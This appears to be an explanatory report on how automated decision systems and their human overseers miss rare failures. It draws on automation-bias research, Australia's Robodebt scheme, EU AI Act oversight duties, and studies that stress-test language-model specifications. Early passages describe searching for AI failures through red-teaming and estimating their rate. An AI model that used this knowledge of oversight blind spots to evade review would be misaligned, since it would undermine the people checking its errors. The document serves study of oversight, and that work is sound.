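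A search can find a failure in an hour that random testing would miss for years, and it gives engineers a concrete example to study. Yang and colleagues note that such an example does not show how often the failure occurs. According to Anthropic, a search can find failures too rare to happen in practice and miss common ones by looking in the wrong places. Wu and Hilton add that training a model on the failures one search method found often gives little protection against other methods.

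A search still needs a goal, and the choice of goal limits what new failures it can find. A search for weapon-making instructions will find new ways to obtain them, but it will not find an agent that deletes files. A broader goal, such as finding any action the user would object to, can uncover failures that nobody had listed, but it also produces more false alarms for people to check.

Search and estimation can support each other. According to Wu and Hilton, testers can turn any search method into importance sampling if they can calculate how likely it was to produce each input. Forecasts can also help testers choose how to search. Anthropic tried to predict whether a cheap or an expensive attack-writing model would find the riskier request on the same budget. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more frequent winner. When the two results differed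 by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

A search that finds no failures can still be used to estimate an upper limit on how often such searches succeed. The Alignment Research Center suggests treating a red team as a process that produces inputs and asking how likely it is to find a failure. If 300 independent attempts find nothing, the rule of three puts the chance that the next one succeeds below about 1%, with 95% confidence. This limit applies only to attempts like that team's, so it is weak evidence of how often a user with more time or a different idea would succeed.

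Testers can also estimate what share of failures are of kinds not yet discovered, using the proportion of observed failures that are the only ones of their kind (the singleton rate). If a random sample of real use contains 40 failures and ten are singletons, the next failure has about a 25% chance of being of a new kind. The estimate requires a random sample, because a deliberate search for failures finds some kinds far more easily than others. It also covers only failures that someone can recognise.

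The benefits office would need both a search for failures and a random sample. A program could vary the files of invented living claimants until the system wrongly stopped paying one of them. This search might show that the system relies on the register even when the file contains a form the claimant signed last week. But it could not show how often the register lists living people as dead. To estimate that, the office would have to check a random sample of the people listed as dead.

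## How human reviewers miss rare cases, and what helps

Organisations usually rely on people to catch the failures that tests miss. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI systems in use, 74% of which depended mainly on human evaluation. People can notice things that no test covers, and they can follow up, as when a clerk phones a claimant. But people get worse at spotting a type of error as it becomes rarer, and they often defer to a system that is usually right.

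### What automation leaves to people

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers who distrust human operators automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operators. The operators must also monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over is the hardest part of the job, and automation removes the daily practice that would prepare them for it.

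An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An operator who has only watched the controls for years may have lost this skill. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades without use. A person who takes over suddenly doesn't know what the plant has been doing, so operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for how it was running.

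Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators keep a log may not keep them attentive, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. But the half-hour limit may not apply to all work. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) cites research suggesting that attention may hold up better among people who read mammograms in a clinic, where finding disease is a strong motive.

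In the benefits office, a clerk who used to decide every claim by hand would have met a few living claimants whom the register listed as dead, so she would know that this happens and whom to phone. A clerk hired after automation may only have approved lists of stopped payments. Bainbridge mentions the same concern about automated plants, where the first operators relied on skills they had learned through manual work, and later operators would not have those skills.

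Her paper is mostly argument, with few measurements. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), also a position paper, applies similar reasoning to AI agents and argues that prolonged use of them erodes the judgement that overseers need.

### Rare targets

There is much better evidence that people overlook rare things. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had people search for targets in simulated baggage. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to Kunar and colleagues. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

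Experts also miss more cases when those cases are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Only about 1% of the patients the radiologists saw in that period had cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one sitting, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic.

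The two readings differed in setting as well as in how common cancer was. An experiment that changed only how common cancer was is hardly possible, because radiologists would notice if half their patients suddenly had cancer. They presumably tried at least as hard with patients they believed were real as they did in the laboratory, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain the difference in results.

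Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People could tell targets from other items about equally well whether targets were rare or common, but they demanded more evidence before reporting a rare one. Professionals and novices did not reliably differ. In the standard theory of such decisions, someone who wants to minimise the total cost of errors should report a target only if the evidence is at least β times as likely with a target present as without one, where

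β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

and p is the share of cases that contain a target. If both errors cost the same, β is 1 when half the cases contain a target and 99 when 1% do, so reluctance to report rare targets makes sense. But if a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, β at 1% is only about 2. A reviewer who adjusts for rarity and forgets the cost will miss far too much. Kunar and colleagues found that untrained people missed fewer cancers after reading about the medical importance of the task, which fits this account.

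Lowering the threshold also produces false alarms. Evans and colleagues' radiologists wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, though that difference could be chance. If the figures are taken at face value, radiologists who read 10,000 patients' scans, 100 of them showing cancer, would find 18 more cancers at the laboratory rates than at the clinic rates. They would also raise about 690 more false alarms, or 39 for each extra cancer. If the target occurred once in 100,000 cases, there would be about 39,000 more false alarms for each extra find.

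A reviewer who sees many common errors can still overlook rare ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an airport-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The items differed in appearance, so frequency may not explain the whole gap.

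Laboratory experiments may exaggerate the effect. Caruso and colleagues found it was larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right, which seldom happens at work, and small studies tended to report more extreme results. Most of the experiments also used targets that appeared in 2% to 5% of cases, so they provide little evidence about errors that occur once in 100,000 cases.

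Psychologists also disagree about why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attribute most misses to wandering attention. If they are right, breaks would help more than instructions to be less cautious.

### Deferring to the system

The searchers in these experiments usually had to form their own view, but people reviewing an AI system's work often see its answer first. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes one way to measure it, which is to count how often people drop their own correct judgement after seeing the system's wrong answer.

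Some of the largest effects come from radiology. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

| Readers | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
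|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the experts got most of these cases wrong. A real product would presumably be wrong far less than 30% of the time, so the experiment cannot show how radiologists treat a system whose errors are rare.

Average scores can hide the problem in people, as they do in models. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) reports a study by Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute in which 416 people judged an AI's answers, some with help from an AI assistant. People working alone were right 62.5% of the time, and those with an assistant were right 61.7% or 64.5% of the time, depending on the assistant. But people working alone caught 36.7% of the AI's errors, while those with help caught 20.6%. Overall accuracy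 stayed similar because the assistants made people better at recognising correct answers.

People may not notice when a system gets worse. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, describes an experiment in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose reliability fell in steps from 90% to zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to 58%. Only 12.5% mentioned unprompted that the AI had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked. However, more than a third of the participants were still in training, and few real systems fail so completely.

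A visible failure can make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised AI agents whose work sometimes contained defects that caused no obvious error. When a task with one of these defects came right after a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24 defects. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. The samples are small, but the pattern would matter for rare failures, which usually follow thousands of correct results.

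Evidence from ordinary work is less alarming. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks like those in their own work, and similar studies that did find bias found much less of it. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with the general public, neither group switched to a wrong AI recommendation more than 9% of the time. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment and the notes of doctors who did not.

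The clinic trial tested whether the notes shifted overall, not what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong about an unusual patient. Motivated experts probably resist bad advice in their own field fairly well if something in front of them contradicts it, but the benefits clerk sees nothing in the claimant's entry that would do so.

### The arithmetic of spot checks

Organisations that cannot review every decision often review a random sample. Suppose a system makes a million decisions a day and fails in 1 of every 100,000, which is ten failures a day. If reviewers check 1% of the decisions, their sample will include a failure about once every ten days. They have a 5% chance of sampling no failures in 30 days, even though the system will fail about 300 times in that period.

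At five minutes each, the checks take about 833 hours a day, or the full-time work of 104 people. The organisation therefore pays for over 1,000 working days of review for each failure a reviewer sees. If reviewers miss 30% of failures, as the radiologists did in the clinic, they will catch one every two weeks. If they also wrongly flag 1% of the correct decisions, they will raise about 1,400 false alarms for each failure they catch. At that ratio, whoever handles the alarms may start to dismiss them.

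The sample is still useful for estimating how often the system fails, because a year of checks will include about 36 failures, but it does little to protect the other 3,600 or so people.

### Choosing which decisions people see

Reviewers will see more failures if the system sends them the decisions with low confidence scores. Suppose six of the ten daily failures are spread evenly among the 10,000 decisions with the lowest scores, and the other four have high scores.

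| Daily checks | Failures the system was unsure about | Failures it was confident about |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 at random | One every 17 days | One every 25 days |
| 10,000 least certain | 6 a day | None |
| 9,000 least certain, 1,000 at random | 5.4 a day | One every 250 days |
| 5,000 least certain, 5,000 at random | 3 a day | One every 50 days |

Escalating the least certain decisions to reviewers finds 60 times as many failures as random checks for the same effort. Failures also make up a larger share of the cases reviewers see, which should help them notice more of them. But reviewers will never see confident errors, such as those made by a model that has learned to rely on the register.

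The quality of the confidence scores also affects how much work people must review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 29.6% of one system's work and 39.2% of the other's, about a third more.

Organisations can also choose cases by risk, for example by checking large payments or types of claim that have gone wrong before. This has the same weakness, because someone has to know what a risky case looks like. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on payments in the American food assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to their target, and adding ordinary review of other cases raised that to 25. When the AI flagged all detectable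 errors, 21 jurisdictions met their target with flagged cases alone and 27 with ordinary review added. Ordinary review still helped because only it could find the types of error the AI could not detect.

These results come from a model, but like the table, they suggest that reviewers should not spend all their time on the cases a system rates as risky. How much time to reserve for random checks depends on the number of confident errors, which only random checks can reveal.

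### Planted test cases

Airports in many countries insert images of fake weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, then tell the screener that the weapon was a test. They do this mainly to train and monitor staff. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) examined whether planted targets also help people find real ones.

In one experiment, 32 students looked for a T or an O among similar letters. Adding one planted case for every three real ones raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant rise in false alarms. Planting seems to work because it makes targets feel more common. But when every planted target was of one kind, the students got no better at finding the other kind. Eye tracking showed they looked first at shapes resembling the target planted most often.

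Planted cases are therefore a good way to keep reviewers alert to known exceptions, but they may not help reviewers notice unknown ones. Finding a letter is also much simpler than judging a benefits claim. In medicine, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each mammogram. The evidence on whether a second reader helps is mixed, and adding one doubles the cost of reading.

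Other remedies have worked less well. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried several, and the only one that raised detection was giving people bursts of searches in which targets were common and they received feedback. This also raised false alarms. Kunar and colleagues falsely told some participants that they were missing about 40% of cancers when most people missed 20%. These participants then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, so they had become more willing to report cancer but no better at recognising it.

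Planted cases also help estimate how many failures reviewers miss. If reviewers check 1% of cases for a year, catch 70% of the planted failures, and find 25 real ones, the sample probably contained about 36 real failures, and the system probably failed about 3,600 times. This assumes that the planted failures are as hard to spot as the real ones. The office also has to remove the planted cases before anyone acts on them, as Evans and colleagues did by blocking their planted mammograms from official reports.

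The results can also help managers choose reviewers. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) reports that people vary widely in their ability to tell faces apart, so some are much better suited than others to checking facial-recognition matches.

### Practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practice on a simulator if that was impossible. Operators can learn how a process generally behaves on a crude simulator, but they need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of a fixed response to each fault. She also thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions didn't cover.

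These proposals are plausible, but Bainbridge did not measure how much they help. The benefits office could have clerks decide a few claims each week without seeing the system's answer, and practise on invented claimants whose records contradict each other. Regular practice might keep clerks in the habit of asking what else could explain a record.

Making physicians commit to a view just before they saw the AI's answer did not help them in the study Neely describes. In the final stage, those who decided first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

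### Time and authority for unusual cases

Extra time helps only if reviewers can use it to learn something. Becker and colleagues note that the low-prevalence effect persisted when people had to wait before answering, and also when they were shown which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. But effort matters when reviewers have to look elsewhere for the evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took more work.

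*Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured how much looking things up helps a reviewer, though it tested an AI rather than a person. The researchers put errors into drafts about company accounts, and the AI checked the drafts. It caught none of the errors when it could not consult the accounts, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

A half-hour investigation takes as long as six five-minute checks, so it finds more errors per hour if the quick check catches fewer than a sixth of the errors that the investigation would. For the claimant listed as dead, the quick check catches nothing. If the office stops 200 people's payments each day because the register lists them as dead, spending half an hour on each would take 100 hours, about an eighth of the time that the random checks took.

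The investigator also needs the authority to restart a payment. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024) report in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* that holding officials accountable for their decisions seems to make them less likely to accept a system's output at face value. They also recommend that organisations effectively bar staff from changing a system's output where it performs much better than people, since the changes can make results worse.

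That advice makes sense for routine cases, where a clerk who overrules an accurate system will usually be wrong. But if the office applied it to every case, the clerk couldn't help the rare claimant the system misjudged. A system can be better than people on average but worse on a rare type of case, so the office should compare them on each type before choosing whose decision is final.

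## How rules and institutions handle people and events that do not fit

A clerk who recognises an exceptional situation can handle it correctly only if the rules let her. General rules gave wrong results in unusual cases long before anyone automated them, and philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about what officials should do when that happens.

### Why general rules misfire

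In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argued that laws have to be general, but that on some subjects no general statement is right every time. His remedy was equity, which means deciding the unusual case as the lawmaker would have if they had known about it. He compared equity to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the shape of a stone.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park, which plainly covers an ordinary car but may or may not cover an electric toy car. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he called this uncertainty at the edges of a rule its "open texture". Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not decided what they would want in each one.

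A clear rule can also give the wrong result. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), Frederick Schauer described rules as generalisations that fit their purpose imperfectly. Suppose a restaurant bans dogs to protect customers from disturbance. The ban is over-inclusive because it keeps out dogs that would bother nobody, and under-inclusive because it lets in other animals that would disturb customers. The benefits office's rule has both faults, because it cuts off the living claimant whom the register lists as dead and keeps paying people whose deaths nobody has registered.

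Schauer still thought officials often had good reason to follow such rules. An official who is allowed to depart from a rule will sometimes do so wrongly, and people find it harder to plan when they cannot predict the result. On this view, it is worth accepting some wrong results in unusual cases to avoid these problems.

### From the caseworker to the designer

Automation changes who decides unusual cases. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), by Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, describes Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. Officials at first dealt with people directly, then through forms on a screen, and later software decided the routine cases by itself. Discretion moved from caseworkers to the people who designed the software. These designers have to define terms such as "income" and "household" in advance, without meeting the claimants whom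 the definitions don't fit.

The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a system that assessed whether sick people qualified for a caregiver paid by the state. One field covered foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for one person because that person was an amputee. A caseworker with discretion could have taken the amputation into account, but the form had no field for it. Programmers may also have to interpret a vague policy to turn it into code, and so end up making policy themselves.

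Automation has advantages too. Coglianese (2023), in *Law and Empathy in the Automated State*, points out that much of administrative law exists to control officials' discretion, and that software has no interests of its own. Coglianese argues that American agencies could justify relying on an AI system much as they justify relying on a thermometer, by showing that it works as designed. That comparison is weaker for rare cases, because an AI system can pass its validation and then fail on a type of case the validation did not include, while a thermometer that reads correctly in one refrigerator will probably do so in the next. Coglianese also thinks people will still need ways to reach a human official who listens to them.

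### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme did great harm with a fixed rule and no machine learning. To find overpaid benefits, the government compared the income recipients had reported with their tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the scheme spread income from a longer period, often a whole year, evenly across the fortnights.

Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She earns nothing while on benefits, but averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200, she appears to have been entitled to only A$200 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, that produces a false debt of A$5,200.

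Averaging can also understate a real debt. In the table, each person earned A$26,000 in the year and received the full benefit for 13 fortnights. The two who worked while claiming did not report their earnings.

| Pattern of work | Real overpayment | Debt from averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Worked, then claimed | A$0 | A$5,200 |
| Worked steadily all year | A$5,200 | A$5,200 |
| Worked only while claiming | A$7,800 | A$5,200 |

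The benefit rates are invented, but the method is reliable only for people with steady incomes. Many people claim benefits because they have just lost a job or have irregular work, so the people it produced wrong results for were not rare among claimants. Robodebt is therefore poor evidence that scarce data causes harm, but much better evidence of how long a wrong result can last when the usual safeguards do not correct it.

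Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’*. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's finding that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) says the commission criticised several public officials, including a former social services minister, for failing to properly investigate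 the use of averaging. In a sealed chapter, the commission recommended referring several people for prosecution.

The government had plenty of warning. Robodebt had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, three years before the government stopped relying on averaging alone, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that oversight agencies held several inquiries and a tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging while the scheme continued. The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes that the commission's report criticised two of the oversight agencies, the offices of the Information Commissioner and the Commonwealth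 Ombudsman.

In 2020, the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging. A court approved another settlement in June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, more than the unlawful debts it had tried to collect.

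### The right to be an exception

Under Robodebt, people had to disprove their debts, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) argues for putting more of the burden on the decision-maker, who should not presume that a rule learned from data suits a particular person, however accurate it is on average. Before doing harm, the decision-maker should try to rule out that the person is an exception, and should try harder when the possible harm is greater.

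How much care is enough depends on harm, individualisation and uncertainty. Individualisation is the amount of relevant information about the person that the rule uses. More information usually helps, but it can also leave less evidence for comparison. For example, a system that compares a patient with similar earlier patients will find fewer of them as it considers more details. Some uncertainty remains however much information the system uses. Cen and Raghavan give the extreme example of predicting at birth that a child will one day commit murder. Even a rule that used every fact available then could not justify confining the child for life.

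A decision can violate this right without being wrong. A defendant who is denied bail can never prove that he would have come to court, but he can show that the judge relied on a score too uncertain for such a serious decision. A sentence chosen by flipping a coin would violate the right even if it turned out to be correct.

Cen and Raghavan leave the measurement of harm to other work, but a simple calculation shows how their principle might apply. Suppose that wrongly stopping a claimant's payments does 50 units of harm, and that a phone call to settle whether she is alive imposes a burden of 0.1 units. The office should call whenever the chance that she is alive exceeds 0.1/50, or 0.2%. If a register is right about 99% of the people it lists as dead, a listed claimant has about a 1% chance of being alive, so the office should still call.

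They also propose a way to challenge decisions, modelled on American employment discrimination law. The claimant would first have to show that the office neglected harm, individualisation or uncertainty. The office could reply that doing better would have taken too many resources or harmed other people disproportionately. The claimant could still win by proposing a practical alternative, such as phoning people if the office said it could not visit everyone on the list.

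American courts require individual consideration in some cases. In 1976, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because they ignored the character of the offender and the circumstances of the offence. But in *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let a judge consult a risk score whose method was a trade secret, partly because Eric Loomis could have checked the information about himself that went into the score. Cen and Raghavan object that the score's accuracy across many defendants did not show that it suited his case.

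More training data would protect only some exceptions. Cen and Raghavan point out that a person can also be an exception because the model is too simple, because conditions have changed, or because nobody recorded the relevant fact. A university that admits students by grades and undergraduate subject will overlook a good applicant with years of relevant work, no matter how many past applications it studies.

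### Consistency and gaming

Cen and Raghavan argue that the right to be an exception demands appropriate care, so a decision-maker can respect it and still make mistakes. This means people can't cancel a decision they dislike just by claiming to be an exception, but individual exceptions still have drawbacks.

One reason to limit exceptions is consistency. If officials can make exceptions, two people in the same circumstances may get different results because one argued better or met a kinder official.

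But consistency can leave an unusual person worse off. Suppose ten employers each have an 80% chance of misjudging an unusual applicant. If they decide independently, there is about an 89% chance that at least one judges her correctly. If all ten use the same software with the same error rate, the chance is 20%. Real employers share some prejudices, so the difference would be smaller in practice.

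People can also exploit exceptions. A dead claimant's relatives could keep collecting her payments by insisting that she is alive. A phone call might not expose them, but a visit would, though it costs more. An exception is hard to exploit if officials can check the facts cheaply. Claims about hardship or good intentions are easier to fake, so an office that accepts them without evidence may soon receive many more.

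### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including some that decide who gets public services (European Commission, *AI Act*). The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce its output. A fixed formula such as income averaging would therefore probably fall outside the Act, even if it caused great harm.

The current data rule, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires training and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Representative data can still contain almost no rare cases, because even a random sample leaves many of them out.

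Other parts of Article 10 could help more. Developers must identify data gaps that would prevent them from complying with the Act, and consider the setting where people will use the system. A regulator could read this as requiring a benefits system's data to include living claimants whom the register lists as dead. But the article sets no minimum number of examples, and developers cannot list a gap nobody has thought of. They could at least report the singleton rate, to show roughly how much is missing.

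The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires developers to build systems that let people notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and override the output "in any particular situation". In principle this covers unusual cases, but a clerk who is able to override the output may see nothing in the file that would make her do so. The article requires two people to confirm a result separately only for certain biometric identification systems, and it allows exceptions even for those.

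Oversight often depends on which cases reach a person. For *Documenting Deployment with Fabric*, Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues (2025) interviewed practitioners about 20 AI systems in use and found four levels of human oversight. At the lowest level, the AI's output is final. In "conditionally autonomous" systems, a person decides only some cases, such as those in which the AI's confidence is low, so confident errors can go unreviewed. At the two stricter levels, a person approves every output or does the work with the AI's help. The researchers recruited participants partly through personal networks, so the sample cannot show how common each level is.

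The EU has postponed these duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amending regulation, which came into force on 27 July 2026. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, including the public services mentioned above, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Developers who meet the official European standards can presume they comply with the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management. Developers therefore have no official standard for how much data on rare cases is enough. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers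 the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the amendments mainly provided more time.

### Hardship clauses and appeals

A hardship clause lets an official set a rule aside when applying it would be unreasonably harsh, which is close to Aristotle's idea of equity. The Netherlands added one to its law on income-related benefits in 2020, after its tax authority had made thousands of parents repay large amounts of childcare benefit, often over small mistakes. Such a clause helps when the facts are right but the rule gives a bad result. The claimant whom the register lists as dead instead needs someone to correct a fact. Either way, an automated system has to pass the case to an official with the authority to act.

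Appeals can correct factual errors as well as harsh results, but they help only those who appeal. If 5% of the 400,000 people affected by Robodebt had appealed and all had won, the other 380,000 would still have had a debt. Before they can appeal, people have to realise that the decision is wrong, and someone who trusts an official calculation may pay without questioning it.

The government could have learned from the tribunal's decisions against averaging that the whole method was unsound. An agency could require its managers to review a rule, and suspend it if necessary, once a certain number of appeals succeed on the same ground. For rare cases that number would have to be low, perhaps two or three.

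### Incident reports

The AI Act will also require companies that supply high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes this as an early warning system for harmful patterns. The deadlines, set out in the European Commission's *Article 73*, depend on what happened:

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
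| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

The reporting period starts when the supplier, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. If an error looks like a routine success, nobody notices it and the period never starts. The duty also covers only serious incidents, whereas the American aviation scheme collects near misses too. A clerk who almost stopped a living claimant's payments would have nothing to report under Article 73.

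The article does help with errors that are rare in any one country. If 54 similar incidents are spread evenly across the EU's 27 member states, each national authority sees two, which may look like coincidence. National authorities must report every serious incident to the European Commission, which could see all 54 together. It would still need staff to compare the reports and recognise what they have in common.

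Sources disagree on when this duty starts to apply. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026, while Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* gives the postponed dates of December 2027 and August 2028. The later dates are more plausible in practice because the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying those systems do not apply yet.

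Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make developers more willing to file one.

### Written rules for AI models

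General-purpose models receive requests that no lawmaker or software designer anticipated. Developers therefore write constitutions or model specifications, which describe how a model should behave, and use them in training. Like laws, these documents can be vague, incomplete or inconsistent.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for such faults by making principles conflict. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that forced a choice between the two values, and versions that leaned towards one or the other. In one request, a user wanted a paragraph, with no caveats, promising a company's board that moving to the cloud would definitely halve IT costs.

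Twelve leading models of the time answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly in favour of it). Disagreement was measured as the standard deviation of the twelve scores, for whichever of the two values gave the larger figure. The threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, which is the result if half the models score 5 and half score 2. Of some 300,000 requests, more than 70,000 produced disagreement among most of the models.

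Zhang and colleagues then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each answer complied. The judges flagged all five answers as violations on 9.7% of the requests where the five models disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of the requests where the models disagreed least. If five very different answers all seem to break the specification, there may be no answer that would satisfy it.

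Some of the specification's rules conflicted directly when a request had both a legitimate research use and a dangerous one. Answering could break the safety rules, while refusing could break the principle that the model should "assume best intentions". In other cases the specification gave too little guidance. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun, but some suggested safer ways to stay protected and others offered no alternative. The judges found all the answers equally compliant.

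The exact percentages are uncertain because the judges often disagreed. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of 5,000 answers as non-compliant or ambiguous, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged about 36%. Claude rated one answer about how banks assess loans as compliant, but o3 rated it as a violation because it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice. Zhang and colleagues attribute most such disagreements to unclear wording in the specification, though some could be the judges' errors.

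The study also cannot show how often such conflicts occur in real use, because it used requests designed to cause them. Its method is still useful for finding unclear rules before users do, but it is less likely to find situations that involve none of the listed values. Developers may also have fixed some of these faults in later specifications.

### Explicit rules or trained judgement

Developers can respond to such gaps by adding rules or by training models to use judgement. Anthropic said in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 that it generally preferred judgement to strict rules, apart from a few absolute prohibitions. Explicit rules are easier for outsiders to check and harder for a user to argue around, but judgement lets a model take account of facts the author of a rule never considered.

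Whether a fixed rule or a model using judgement works better depends on how common the exceptions are and how much harm an error does. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 cases are exceptions. A fixed rule that gets every routine case right and every exception wrong makes 1,000 errors. A model that gets 2% of the routine cases and 20% of the exceptions wrong makes 2,180.

| | Routine errors | Exceptional errors | Harm if an exceptional error costs 50 |
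|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Judgement | 1,980 | 200 | 11,980 |

Judgement leads to more than twice as many errors as rules do, but less than a quarter of the harm. It leads to less harm whenever an error in an exceptional case is more than about 2.5 times as harmful as one in a routine case. If only one case in 10,000 is an exception, however, that threshold rises to about 250 times. Schauer's defence of rules is therefore strongest where exceptions are very rare and mistakes about them do limited harm.

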